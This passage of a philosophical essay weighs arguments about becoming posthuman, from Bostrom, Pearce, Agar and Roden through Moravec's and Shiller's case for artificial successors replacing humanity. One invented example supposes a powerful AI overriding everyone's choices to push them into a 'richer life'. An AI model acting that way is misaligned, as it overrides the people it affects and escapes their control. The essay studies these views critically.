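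Bostrom makes the change less alarming by describing it in stages. At first you feel stronger, and your knee stops hurting. You concentrate better, remember names when you need them and hear structure in music that you used to miss. You watch less television, join a jazz band as a saxophonist, and set up a local branch of a charity for political prisoners. All this is still within the human range. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language descended from English that lets you share thoughts no unaugmented human could have, and you play a new kind of game that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years.

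He says that the early stages improve your life by any reasonable criteria. Most people would probably agree, though he has chosen the changes carefully. You also stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new friends who discuss more serious things. Someone who enjoyed those weekends may count that as a loss. The story is persuasive mainly because no stage looks frightening from the one before it. But someone who took the same first steps might be much worse off at 170 than the person in the story.

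*Letter from Utopia* makes a similar case in the form of a letter from a posthuman to the reader, who is its earlier self. The posthuman urges the reader to bring about three transformations, which match the three capacities: make life secure, expand cognition and raise well-being. Bostrom was using this device by the end of 2005, when he published a version in which the writer claims to be "a coming phase of you".

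Addressing the reader in this way moves the argument from the first thesis to the second. If the writer's life really would be your own, you have the same sort of reason to want it as a twenty-year-old has to want a comfortable old age. The writer also asks you to remember the best moment you have had, and the wish that life could always be like that, which makes your own memory part of the evidence. Addressing you directly also gives you some responsibility, since the writer cannot exist unless people now alive do the necessary work.

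Bostrom wrote "Letter from Utopia" in the voice of a happy posthuman who is one of your possible future selves. The letter is worthless as testimony, because a wretched posthuman is also one of your possible futures and could write a very different letter. The narrator does warn against haste, because emotions have functions and people who try to engineer paradise before they are wise enough may build a fool's paradise.

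The letter's posthuman writer also says, "What I have is not more of what you have," which fits badly with the rest of Bostrom's case. In the 2008 paper, his main reason for wanting a posthuman life is that we already want more of what we have. If the writer is right, our wish for a better memory is weaker evidence than Bostrom suggests that we would want to become someone like the writer.

### Raising the hedonic baseline

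David Pearce's plan to raise the hedonic baseline would remove much of this uncertainty. He too expects posthumans to enter states of mind that nobody has experienced, and he admits that we don't know what most of them would be like. But rebuilt reward circuitry would make the new states feel good, whatever else changed.

Hedonic adaptation also supports the proposal. To the extent that people return to a baseline level of happiness after their circumstances change, raising that baseline does more for them than improving their circumstances. Adaptation would even help them, because after bad luck they would return to a high level of happiness.

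One objection is that pain is useful, since a person who felt none might leave his hand on a hot stove. Bostrom, citing Pearce, suggests that differently built minds might be guided by gradients of pleasure instead. Touching the stove would then feel less wonderful than not touching it, and that difference would make the person pull his hand away. No one knows whether a brain could react to a lesser pleasure as urgently as ours react to pain.

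Pearce himself gives an example of how hard it may be to change one trait at a time. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seem to be more sensitive to pain. A person who made the same change might then have to alter a second gene to dull the pain, and the complications would multiply. Pearce expects accidents and personal tragedies. Proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades, and he doubts that regulators would approve most of them. He points out that ordinary reproduction is also an unregulated genetic experiment, but evolution has had a long time to remove the combinations that fail badly.

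Even if Pearce's plan worked completely, the result would differ from the posthuman in Bostrom's story, who can get upset or angry when there is good reason to. In the future Pearce wants, a father at his child's funeral would feel nothing worse than a milder form of joy. Many people would say he had lost something important, even though he couldn't feel the loss. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself can't agree with them, but Bostrom can, because his definition of emotional capacity includes responding appropriately.

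### Happiness, growth and choice

Goertzel also doubts that feeling good is enough. His 2004 principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth is to maximise happiness, growth and choice together. He includes growth to rule out a universe of unchanging bliss.

But valuing growth doesn't protect anyone in particular. If the matter and energy that sustain one human could instead sustain a happier and more complex mind, a principle based only on happiness and growth would favour painlessly destroying the human and building the other mind. Goertzel sees this implication, and adds choice partly to avoid it. Valuing choice gives a reason to help an unhappy mind grow instead of replacing it. He thinks a moderate degree of compassion follows from the three values together, so he does not list it as a fourth.

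Goertzel's principle concerns what would be good for the universe, whereas Bostrom's theses concern what would be good for the individual. Of Goertzel's three values, only choice directly protects a human who would rather not be replaced by something better.

He doesn't say how much weight each value should have, and one of his cases shows how much depends on the answer. In it, everybody decides to live alone in a simulated world and play video games forever. Nobody's choice interferes with anyone else's, but the players aren't very happy and have stopped learning. Imagine a powerful AI could end the games and push everyone into a richer life. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

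| | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Total with equal weights | Total if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the players alone | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| End the games | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The AI should end the games if happiness, growth and choice have equal weight, but leave the players alone if choice counts double. Goertzel also considers a variant of his principle in which choice comes first, and happiness and growth matter only when one being's will conflicts with another's. Under that variant the players could keep playing forever, whatever the scores. He sees this as a drawback of the variant and prefers the more flexible version.

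So he would rather keep open the possibility of overriding everyone's choice. People who want to be certain that they will be allowed to stay human should prefer the variant.

### From a little more to vastly more

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Andrés Vaccari rejects the argument that we should become posthuman because it would be better than being human, which he calls the beneficence argument. He still considers it the only morally compelling reason on offer, and Bostrom its most articulate defender.

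One of Vaccari's main objections is that nobody can calculate the benefit. Posthumanity would result from countless decisions by people with different values, and those values might change as their circumstances did. We therefore cannot tell what the outcome would be, and Vaccari says that something unknown cannot be a reason to act. This is a strong objection to a plan for redesigning the species, which is his main target. It is weaker against Bostrom's theses, because they concern what could be good for an individual and do not predict how posthumans in general will turn out. But they avoid the objection only because they are modest: the claim that some way of becoming posthuman could be good for most people does not amount to advice to do anything.

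Vaccari also denies that most people share these values. He notes that transhumanism has had a mostly negative or indifferent reception in Japan and other Asian countries, and little influence in Latin America. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with no interest in transhumanism may still go to the doctor, send her children to school and hope to keep her mental abilities in old age, and Bostrom builds on these ordinary wishes.

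Another objection is that capacities are only tools. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia from a book by Allen Buchanan and colleagues. She has great empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but she is a con artist who sells pensioners property that doesn't exist. Her empathy is bad for the pensioners, but Bostrom asks whether a capacity is good for the person who has it, and Cynthia may be doing very well. Vaccari's other example addresses that question better. Parents might give their son a genius for mathematics, only for him to prefer beer and soap operas, or to grow up depressed.

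Bostrom can reply that people also waste money and good health, which are still normally worth having. Vaccari objects that it is hard to determine what "normally" means here, which is a fair objection, since there are no posthumans to observe. Bostrom avoids this problem by assuming a society of posthumans that suits its members about as well as ours suits us. His conclusion therefore applies to people who enter a reasonably well-arranged posthuman world, and he does not predict that there will be one.

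Vaccari also asks why we should want more of something just because it is good. Even if memory is valuable, it isn't clear to him that more memory is more valuable, and he reads Plato as suggesting that some goods are all-or-nothing. Memory plainly isn't, because a man who loses half of his memory is worse off even though he still has the rest. A better version of the question is whether wanting a little more of something is enough to justify wanting vastly more. It isn't, since someone who would like to be two inches taller does not want to be forty feet tall, and a pinch of salt improves a soup that a cupful would ruin. Bostrom accepts that it is logically possible for everyone to want to be only slightly cleverer.

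His observation about gifted people is the best available reply. We can ask people who already have a great deal of something whether they want more. Very tall people seldom wish to be taller, which suggests that the best height lies within the human range. The finest musicians, however, seem keener to improve than the rest of us. So there is no sign that improving such abilities stops being valuable within the human range, and it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped exactly at the top.

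This reply is reasonable but limited. Bostrom acknowledges that his observation is anecdotal, and concedes in a note that great musicians may have had an unusually strong desire to be musical from the start, in which case their keenness would be weak evidence of the ability's value. The argument from coincidence also shows only that the value probably continues for some distance past the human maximum, and it could still run out long before an ability became vastly greater than ours. Bostrom himself concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable up to the highest human level, and "probably beyond that, perhaps up to and including the posthuman level", and his caution about the posthuman level seems about right.

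The reply works better for health, because a very long life is many years of roughly the same kind. A healthy woman of 150 would decide whether she wanted another year, just as a healthy woman of 90 would, and nobody would have to want a thousand years all at once. Bostrom points out that a posthuman healthspan only gives people the option to go on living, and they could decline it at any age. Intelligence is different because each increase alters the mind that will judge the next one. More is not always better even in familiar cases such as memory, where he admits that it isn't obvious how much we ought to forget.

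A gradual route would also partly answer Vaccari's complaint about unknown reasons. People would need to judge only the next step, not endorse a distant condition they couldn't understand. They could use the reports of those who had already taken that step, and stop if the reports were bad. The steps would have to be small and preferably reversible, with time to see how the first volunteers get on, and a rapid singularity might allow none of this.

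Small steps also don't solve the problem that a person can approve of each one and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go at the start. A devout student may be glad of every course she takes at university and graduate as an atheist. She may then think losing her faith was the best thing that ever happened to her, even though she would have dreaded it when she started.

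## By whose standard a posthuman life would be better

A devout student who loses her faith at university and ends up glad of it judges her education by a different standard than she did before. Becoming posthuman could change a person's standards much more than a degree does, so anyone who says the new life is better has to say whose standard they are using.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar judges posthuman life by the standard we have now, and thinks that by this standard most of us should stay roughly as we are. He makes his case in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford (2021) examines at length in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar thinks enhancement is generally good, but that people can have too much of it. He has no objection to moderate enhancement, which might include modifying a person's genes so that they could compete with today's elite athletes.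 He rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

### What a radically enhanced person might lose

Agar's main argument is that many of the things we care about most depend on our having roughly human abilities. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which people love for what they reveal about human beings. A mind that understood every character at a glance might find *Emma* about as absorbing as most adults find a picture book. He says something similar about the distinctively human ways we relate to the people closest to us. In a thesis on *Humanity's End*, Eirik Falao summarises the complaint as alienation from ourselves, our loved ones and experiences that humans value greatly.

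We could enhance ourselves moderately without losing any of this. Someone whose memory became as good as the best human memories could still enjoy Austen, perhaps more than before, and would be better at remembering birthdays.

Children are a harder case. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents fail to relate to children whose minds are far beyond theirs. Some people might not mind having children who regarded them as contemptibly primitive. Others would think such contempt ruled out a worthwhile relationship, and Agar sees nothing wrong with preferring human children for that reason.

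He concludes that radical enhancement would be imprudent for the vast majority of us, but he allows exceptions. Just as it makes sense to jump out of a car that is heading for a cliff, it might make sense to become posthuman if the alternative were death. He also says this argument is no reason to reject radical life extension. In *Humanity's End* he had argued against that separately, predicting that people who did not age would become so afraid of accidents that they would hardly dare do anything. Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of life extension, makes the same prediction and admits to being afraid of driving. Blackford suspects that this fear reflects de Grey's own temperament more than what long lives would be like.

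The argument is therefore mainly about minds, and it seems right that a vastly more intelligent person would lose some things, though it is less clear how much. The cleverest people alive do not seem indifferent to novels or their own families, but they are still well within the human range and may be a poor guide to anyone outside it. A posthuman might also gain things that more than made up for the loss. Agar says that advocates of radical enhancement systematically underrate its drawbacks, and he could be right even if the benefits were greater. To show that the drawbacks are greater, he needs some way of measuring both.

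### Two ways to measure an enhancement

Agar contrasts two ideals for valuing an enhancement. The *objective ideal* values it by how much it increases a capacity, and the *anthropocentric ideal* values it by human standards. Suppose a drug helped a sprinter run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, and machinery in another runner's legs gave him the speed of a cheetah. By the objective ideal, the machinery is far better. By the anthropocentric ideal, the drug might be better, because people care about sprinting partly as a test of what a human body can do, and they would learn little about that from watching the second runner. So the value of an enhancement may rise with its size up to a point and then fall.

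The human-centred measure goes with what Agar calls *species relativism*, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. On this view, posthumans would not be mistaken to prefer posthuman lives. Agar says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that, given his own values, it would be imprudent for him to become either.

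Blackford finds the contrast slightly confusing, and it does seem to conflate two distinctions. The first is between how large a change is and how good it is. We can use a stopwatch to measure how much faster a runner has become without assuming that faster is better. The second is between values that would bind us whatever we cared about and values that depend on what beings like us care about. Agar's relativism needs the second distinction, and the first is irrelevant to it.

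Blackford agrees with Agar that no values bind us in that way, but he doubts that humans share enough values to supply a standard. People nearly everywhere have valued the survival of their society, loved their children and felt some sympathy for outsiders. Beyond this minimum they disagree, often permanently, even within one country. He suggests that Agar should appeal instead to values he shares with his readers.

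This would narrow Agar's argument, but it would still apply to the many people who are attached to their families and to human stories. It would hardly apply to a recluse who lived for mathematics and would gladly give up the rest of human culture for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Is the human-centred standard circular?

An obvious objection is that Agar assumes his conclusion. If only human standards count, it is hardly surprising that a life that is no longer human is judged badly.

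The complaint is unfair because a human standard is only one that humans hold, and it need not favour being human, just as an English wine judge may prefer French wine. The verdict depends on what people value, and some of the things they value count in favour of radical change. Blackford discusses an exchange between the philosophers Samuel Scheffler, who thinks we should embrace our mortality, and Niko Kolodny, who asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Blackford thinks people in many societies may chafe in this way.

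Agar partly agrees. He accepts in *Humanity's End* that people do want longer lives and better minds, and he worries that pursuing these would promote some human values at the expense of others. He therefore avoids the charge of circularity, but he no longer has a simple verdict on whether a posthuman life would be better, because people can weigh the same human values differently. One person might give up novels for a much greater understanding of physics and another might refuse, and both would be judging by human standards.

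Agar has another argument that the enhanced would leave humanity behind. He defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create a breeding barrier between the enhanced and other people. Blackford replies that the barrier would be mainly psychological and perhaps no greater than existing barriers between classes and cultures. Ageless people might tend to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, but some would presumably marry out. In any case, the definition gives Agar's argument little support, because a woman could lose interest in her friends and in everything she used to love and still be able to have children with an ordinary man.

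### The clover and the rhododendron

According to an older objection, every living thing has a natural purpose and does well by being a good specimen of its own kind. A clover would gain nothing by becoming a rhododendron, even though rhododendrons are grander. On this view, a human being does well by living a good human life, and no other kind of life could be better for her.

The example is appealing partly because clovers have no wishes or feelings, so we can only judge how a clover is doing by comparing it with other clovers. People do have wishes, including some about what sort of being to become.

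Bostrom offers a different comparison in *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters between him, the transhumanist James Hughes and Agar. He writes that the opportunity to become posthuman can be good for us much as the opportunity to grow up is good for an infant. Growing up is good for an infant even though it has no idea what adults value. A believer in natural purposes will answer that it is in an infant's nature to become an adult, but not in an adult's nature to become posthuman.

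Agar's own answer depends on what people expect and want. Parents stop an eight-year-old from getting married or joining the army, even if the child argues for it quite well, because they think the future adult would be better informed and might well regret the choice. He says the future adult has this authority because most children want to grow up. Adults who don't expect to be radically enhanced can reject the authority of an imaginary enhanced judge who would dismiss their love for a spouse as worthless.

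He seems right that we need not defer to such a judge. But by his account, a boy who resolved never to grow up, and managed it, would not need to defer to the man he might have become. Most of us would still think the boy had made a mistake. If we are right, a change can be good for someone who neither wants nor expects it, though most of us are adults and may be biased in favor of growing up.

Blackford rejects natural purposes. Evolution has given us none that we are obliged to endorse, and it has left us with plenty of defects. Natural selection has little effect on what happens to bodies after they reproduce, so the decline of old age is a side effect of our evolutionary history and serves no purpose. Blackford suggests that if we do have a nature in the relevant sense, it may be to seek to change ourselves as a species.

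Some transhumanists go further and claim that becoming posthuman serves a natural purpose. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu says that humanity's purpose is to transcend its biology and promote cosmic evolution. Blackford asks why anyone who does not already care about cosmic evolution should adopt this purpose, and finds no convincing answer in the book. The same question applies to anyone who says we ought to stay human because it is natural.

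Without a natural purpose, transhumanists need another goal. The political scientist Charles Rubin, in his chapter of *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), argues that they use a belief in diversity to cover up their ignorance. He points out that this belief is consistent with human extinction, since everyone might choose some way of no longer being human. He finds something nihilistic in a willingness to support many ways of not being human over being human.

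The charge of nihilism seems too strong. Letting people choose is different from preferring one choice, and Bostrom, in a passage quoted by Vaccari, says that some people prefer to stay the way they are and that it would be wrong to impose a single standard on everyone. But Rubin has a point, because the freedom to become posthuman does not give anyone a reason to do it. Hughes, who is sympathetic to the project, comes close to conceding this in the 2007 letters, where he writes that transhumanists need to say what a good life is to ensure that they are enhancing people and not just changing them.

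### What we would want if we knew it

The philosopher David Lewis's theory of value may allow us to count some posthuman goods as our own. As Bostrom explains it, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were fully acquainted with them and had thought about them as clearly as you could. This excludes cravings that people would rather be without, such as a smoker's craving for cigarettes, and desires that rest on confused thinking. Because the test is what you would want once acquainted with a thing, you can value something you have never come across. Vaccari reports Agar's example of a music lover who does not yet appreciate Bach's Mass in B minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once properly acquainted with it.

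Bostrom suggests that some posthuman goods may be like the Mass. We cannot know them with our present faculties, but we might want to want them if we could know them, and in that case they are values for us now. We could then become posthuman without exchanging our own standard for somebody else's. If this argument works, it answers Agar on his own terms, because the theory makes value depend on human dispositions rather than on an objective order of better and worse lives.

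Agar replies that Bostrom has misread Lewis, who was trying to explain the values we have now and warned against imagining things in a way that changes them. His example is a drunk woman who says she wants to drive home. If she fully imagined the journey, she would see dangers she is overlooking, so she doesn't really value driving home. We have to judge this by her actual abilities, so it is irrelevant that a perfectly rational being could probably drive faultlessly when drunk. Agar thinks that what posthumans would enjoy is equally irrelevant to our musical values, as is what we ourselves would enjoy after a lobotomy or decades of heroin addiction.

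So the judge in Bostrom's argument may not be an ordinary human. To be fully acquainted with a posthuman symphony, a person must be able to follow it, and she can't do that with an ordinary human memory. If we give her a posthuman mind, she may approve of the symphony only because we changed her.

This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't affect every case equally, because some changes let people appreciate new things without altering what they care about. If a man blind from birth gained his sight and came to love painting, we would not dismiss his opinion of Vermeer as we would an addict's opinion of heroin. Agar, in an example Vaccari also reports, imagines posthumans with such a keen sense of smell that they enjoy the scent of dog excrement. He reasonably says that this gives us no reason to make our children like it. But the example changes both their sense of smell and which smells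 they like. Someone who gained only the keener sense of smell would presumably find the scent even worse than before.

One could therefore repair Bostrom's argument by giving the judge whatever she needs to perceive a thing, while leaving her other attitudes unchanged. This might work for new kinds of music or colour, but it is less likely to work for a great increase in intelligence, because someone who understood far more than we do would probably come to want different things.

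Bostrom claims that if we examine our own values carefully, we will find some that we cannot fully realise without posthuman capacities. He does not think we should simply defer to posthumans. He accepts that they could be highly intelligent and morally corrupt, and that there is no general reason to value something just because some possible posthuman would. Health is his best example of such a value. Agar himself describes the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value, and Bostrom points out that cancer does not become acceptable when a person turns seventy. He estimates that if nobody died of disease and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would be about a thousand years.

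This argument is persuasive, and it needs no acquainted judge, because we already know what good health is like. But because it relies on that knowledge, it cannot support claims about goods that nobody has yet imagined. Agar compares Bostrom's pursuit of such goods to buying a house without seeing it, and says that it would mean giving up wonderful experiences available only to humans. Living longer may also require a sacrifice. If people lived indefinitely, worries about overpopulation might force many of them to choose between long life and having children. De Grey has chosen not to have children, but Agar says that it wouldn't be mad to choose them.

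Vaccari also objects to Bostrom's picture of a vast space of possible lives with human lives in one small corner. The picture makes leaving the corner seem good, but it does not show where to go. Becoming posthuman could mean growing gills or acquiring eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum, and the picture gives no basis for judging whether either is worth having.

### Choosing to have different values

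The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known account of choices that change the chooser. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Blackford discusses alongside Agar, she describes experiences that teach you something you could not have learned in any other way and also change the standards by which you judge the experience. She asks which preferences should matter more when you decide whether to have such an experience, the ones you have now or the ones you will have afterwards.

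The usual advice about decisions is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and choose the best. With a transformative experience this is hard, since you don't know what it is like. But suppose you could. By your present values, staying human might score seven out of ten and becoming posthuman four. By the values you would have afterwards, staying human might score three and becoming posthuman nine. The posthuman option has the higher total, but there is no obvious reason to add up scores from two different scales. If you use only one set of values, the best choice depends on which set you use.

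Blackford points out that people make choices of this kind all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things. They can make these choices because their present values include some openness to change. Few people want to keep exactly the values they have, and anyone who did would see every transformative choice as bad. Societies change in a similar way. Blackford thinks our ancestors might have prevented the loss of many sexual taboos, or of some of their reasons for going to war, if they had foreseen it, and most of us are glad that they didn't.

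Radical enhancement differs from these cases because nobody has tried it. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student who aspires to be a doctor has met doctors and can see roughly how the job changes people. The first person to be radically enhanced would be more like an adventurer, such as a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", though enhancement would be far more dangerous. In Vaccari's example, a person can sensibly agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it feels like, because he has other reasons to think he will enjoy it. He may know, for instance, that it is safe and that he likes flying. But people know that kite-surfing is reasonably safe because others have done it.

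The first volunteers would supply some of the missing information. But they would be judging by their new values, so their satisfaction would be weak evidence that the change was good, just as a patient's contentment after a lobotomy is weak evidence in favor of lobotomy. The rest of us could still compare what they said with things we care about. If a volunteer told us he had never been happier, and we noticed that he had stopped answering his brother's letters, we would have learned something about what he had gained and lost.

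Blackford concludes that the route to radical enhancement must go through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock. Agar's letter contains a partial reply, which is that dementia is undesirable even when it comes on gradually. The comparison shows only that a bad change does not become good by being slow, but it also suggests a problem with taking stock. People who lose their minds slowly often can't tell how much they have lost, and people who became posthuman slowly might forget why they had cared about the things they gave up. It would help if some people stayed behind at each stage to compare their views with those of the people who went on.

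### Waiting to see what posthumans are like

Others doubt that anyone can judge posthuman lives in advance. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, argues that the only way to evaluate posthumans would be to see them emerge. He gives the name "Wide Human" to the network of people, languages, cities and tools that depend on one another. He counts something as posthuman if it began as part of this network or descends from it, and technology has altered it so much that it no longer belongs. Descendants of such a thing are posthuman too. A 300-year-old woman who still took part in human society would therefore be posthuman in Bostrom's sense but not in Roden's. Roden's definition could also include a machine that had never been a person, provided that it could maintain and reproduce itself without us.

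This definition deliberately leaves open whether posthumans would be better than us. Some might not even have greater capacities, in any simple sense. Roden imagines beings who have developed a rich way of thinking without language and lost the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. Others might have experiences but no sense of being a self. Such a being might be unable to think of its life as going well or badly, and it is hard to see by what standard anyone could say that becoming like that had been good for it.

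Roden thinks this leaves us in a moral bind, which he calls the posthuman impasse. We have a duty to assess what our technology may lead to, since some posthuman worlds might be wonderful and in others everyone might die. But posthumans may be too different from us for us to assess them fairly.

Roden's solution relies on the idea that some features of a process cannot be predicted from its starting point and appear only as it unfolds. If the differences between posthumans and humans are like this, nobody can know them before posthumans exist. Once some did exist, however, people could study them and predict what similar ones would be like. Roden sees no reason to think that posthumans must always be incomprehensible, and imagines beings who could think in both human and posthuman ways and help each side understand the other. He concludes that since we have an interest in evaluating posthumans,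 we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

The conclusion does not follow as easily as he suggests. We ought to assess what we make because we may be about to make it, and that duty gives us no reason to make more. If posthumans were coming anyway, it would be useful to understand them early, but that would only be a reason to pay attention, not to hurry their arrival.

Roden considers an objection from the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on people whose activities might cause widespread harm. Nobody could show in advance that the arrival of posthumans would be harmless. He answers that a principle strict enough to forbid anything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every technological decision, including a decision to give up a technology. A milder principle would require reasonable evidence of harm before anyone took precautions, and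 he thinks this evidence would not exist until the technology was nearly ready. His answer defeats the strict principle but is weaker against the milder one. He has already granted that some posthumans might quickly drive everyone else extinct, and most people would consider that possibility reason enough for caution.

Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, also concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. If he is right, critics of enhancement have the same problem as its advocates. Vaccari acknowledges that his own argument has this consequence, and says that we can't reject enhancement because a posthuman future would be appalling, or pursue it because that future would be glorious.

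A whole posthuman future is much harder to assess than one change to one person. Doctors could tell that recovering from pneumonia was good for a patient, even though they could not have predicted every effect of antibiotics on society. Ignorance also doesn't make all choices equal. A happily married woman who has no idea what posthumans feel for one another knows what she would be risking, but not what she would gain.

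### Failing to imagine something better

People usually fail when they try to imagine a posthuman life far better than any human one, but this is only weak evidence that there is no such life. Suppose you start with a 50% estimate that such a life exists. Suppose also that people would always fail to picture it correctly if it didn't exist, and would still fail 95% of the time if it did, because their minds are too limited. Failing to picture it should then lower your estimate from 50% to about 49%. The numbers are invented, but the estimate will hardly move as long as we would expect to fail in either case.

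Bostrom once made a similar point with a joke about great apes considering whether to evolve into humans. The apes correctly list having plenty of bananas as an advantage, but they miss almost every other advantage of being human. Many descriptions of utopia may be similarly limited when they list better health and longer holidays.

For the same reason, we shouldn't treat the failure as a promising sign. Calling posthuman life wonderful beyond all understanding doesn't help either, because a description that leaves out every familiar good gives readers nothing to want. It is better to start from the best experiences people have had and suppose that minds could go much further in the same direction. Ordinary chemical changes in a brain can make a great difference to how good life feels, so it would be surprising if the best experiences human brains can have were the best that are physically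 possible.

It would be less surprising if our values had a limit. Other minds might be capable of joys that we would not care about even if we understood them perfectly, and by our own standard we would then lose nothing by staying as we are. The apes' list is a mistake only if an ape that really understood opera and mathematics would want to want them, rather than still wanting only the bananas.

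## The view that better minds are a good outcome even if we do not survive

Any comparison between a person's life before and after the change assumes that she survives it. Premise 4 also allows the result to be good if she does not. Some writers rely on this second possibility. They think a future of excellent minds would be good whoever had those minds, a view their critics call *successionism*.

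### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this view attractive by describing intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he was not very alarmed. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and says we should give them every advantage, then bow out when we can no longer contribute. He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

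This view has some merit. Everyone now alive was going to die anyway, and our descendants in 2500 will be strangers to us. If we are glad that they will exist, it is presumably because they will carry on things we care about, and machines might do that too. The Futurist (1999) quotes Moravec's expectation that machines would learn our skills and "share our goals and values".

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful. One of his reasons is that meaning depends partly on a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. Someone who starts a dictionary that will take two centuries to complete needs others to finish it, and she might not care whether they are biological.

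But parents die because they age, and their children don't usually need them to die. The comparison also works only if the machines share our values, which Moravec mostly takes for granted.

Moravec also blurs the difference between having successors and becoming one. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he says that humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. He imagines space full of "Exes". Some are ex-humans, who gave up their legal standing as humans and their right to live on Earth in return for unlimited enhancement. Others are ex-companies, divisions of automated firms that kept going after the parent firm failed. Both kinds redesign themselves and swap design tips until it is hard to tell them apart. This is no loss to someone who cares only about what minds the universe contains, but a person deciding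 whether to convert will care a great deal whether she will be one of them.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. A machine could defeat humanity without meeting this standard, so Faggella opposes an uncontrolled race to build posthuman intelligence.

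### Shiller's argument

Moravec and Faggella mostly offer a vision, but in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller gives an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
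3. Human lives are far from the best possible, so these artificial lives could be much better than ours.
4. Resources are finite, and the land and energy that support humans could support artificial creatures more efficiently.
5. If a sacrifice that is small by comparison would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who those generations are.
6. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people now alive.
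7. So, once we can make such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. Each generation might be much smaller than the last, or one generation might have artificial children instead of human ones. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He would not forbid anyone to have human children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing". In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals too.

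Step 5, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral premise. He starts his defense of it from a claim most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffer from a bad policy would not have existed under a good one. If their lives are still worth living, the bad policy hasn't made them worse off, which makes it hard to explain why the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we must have a duty not to choose a lower level of well-being for whoever comes to exist. He sees no good reason to accept that duty but deny a matching duty to choose the higher level.

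He adds that nearly every large policy will do both harm and good in the far future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything, so the good must have some weight.

This second argument is sound, but it establishes only "some weight", which is not much. Someone can believe that we have a strong reason not to leave future people in misery and a much weaker reason to turn their good lives into superb ones. The weaker reason would justify replacement only if we lost very little by being replaced, so the case for replacement depends heavily on step 6.

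Shiller also considers the alternative of improving existing humans, which is what anyone who hopes to become posthuman wants to do. He replies that our bodies were not built to be easy to fix, so starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The point about food applies to enhanced bodies but hardly to uploads, which would need no farmland.

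### Good for whom?

Shiller's argument relies on a distinction between two ways of valuing an outcome. *Impersonal value* depends on how good the lives in it are, whoever lives them. *Person-affecting value* depends on whom the outcome is better for.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, and we can do one of three things. We can let them live for another hundred years at a moderate level of well-being, six out of ten. We can let them die painlessly tonight and create 1,000 different people, who will live for a hundred years at level nine. Or we can raise the present people to level nine, assuming they survive the change. We calculate the total well-being for each option by multiplying the number of people by the years they live and their level of well-being.

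| | Total well-being | For each present person | For each new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the present people as they are | 600,000 | 600 | Never exists |
| Replace them | 900,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Change them | 900,000 | 900 | Never exists |

From an impersonal point of view, replacing people is exactly as good as changing them, and both are better than leaving them as they are. If changing them could raise them only to level eight, replacing them would be better.

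If we judge replacement by what happens to particular people, it is a disaster for the 1,000 who die. The new people would be glad to be alive, and some philosophers say that creating a happy person benefits him. But if we leave the 1,000 alone and don't create the new people, nobody exists who has missed out, so that choice has no victims.

Derek Parfit claimed that identity is not what matters, but he thought psychological links between a person now and a later person did matter. The new people have no such links to the people they replace, so his claim doesn't settle the question in favour of replacement.

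Shiller's own version is gentler than the one in the table because nobody dies tonight. The choice is between human and artificial descendants, none of whom exist yet, so person-affecting value gives surprisingly little reason to preserve humanity. Human grandchildren who are never born have no more complaint than artificial descendants who are never created. Only people alive now can object on their own behalf, for example because they wanted grandchildren.

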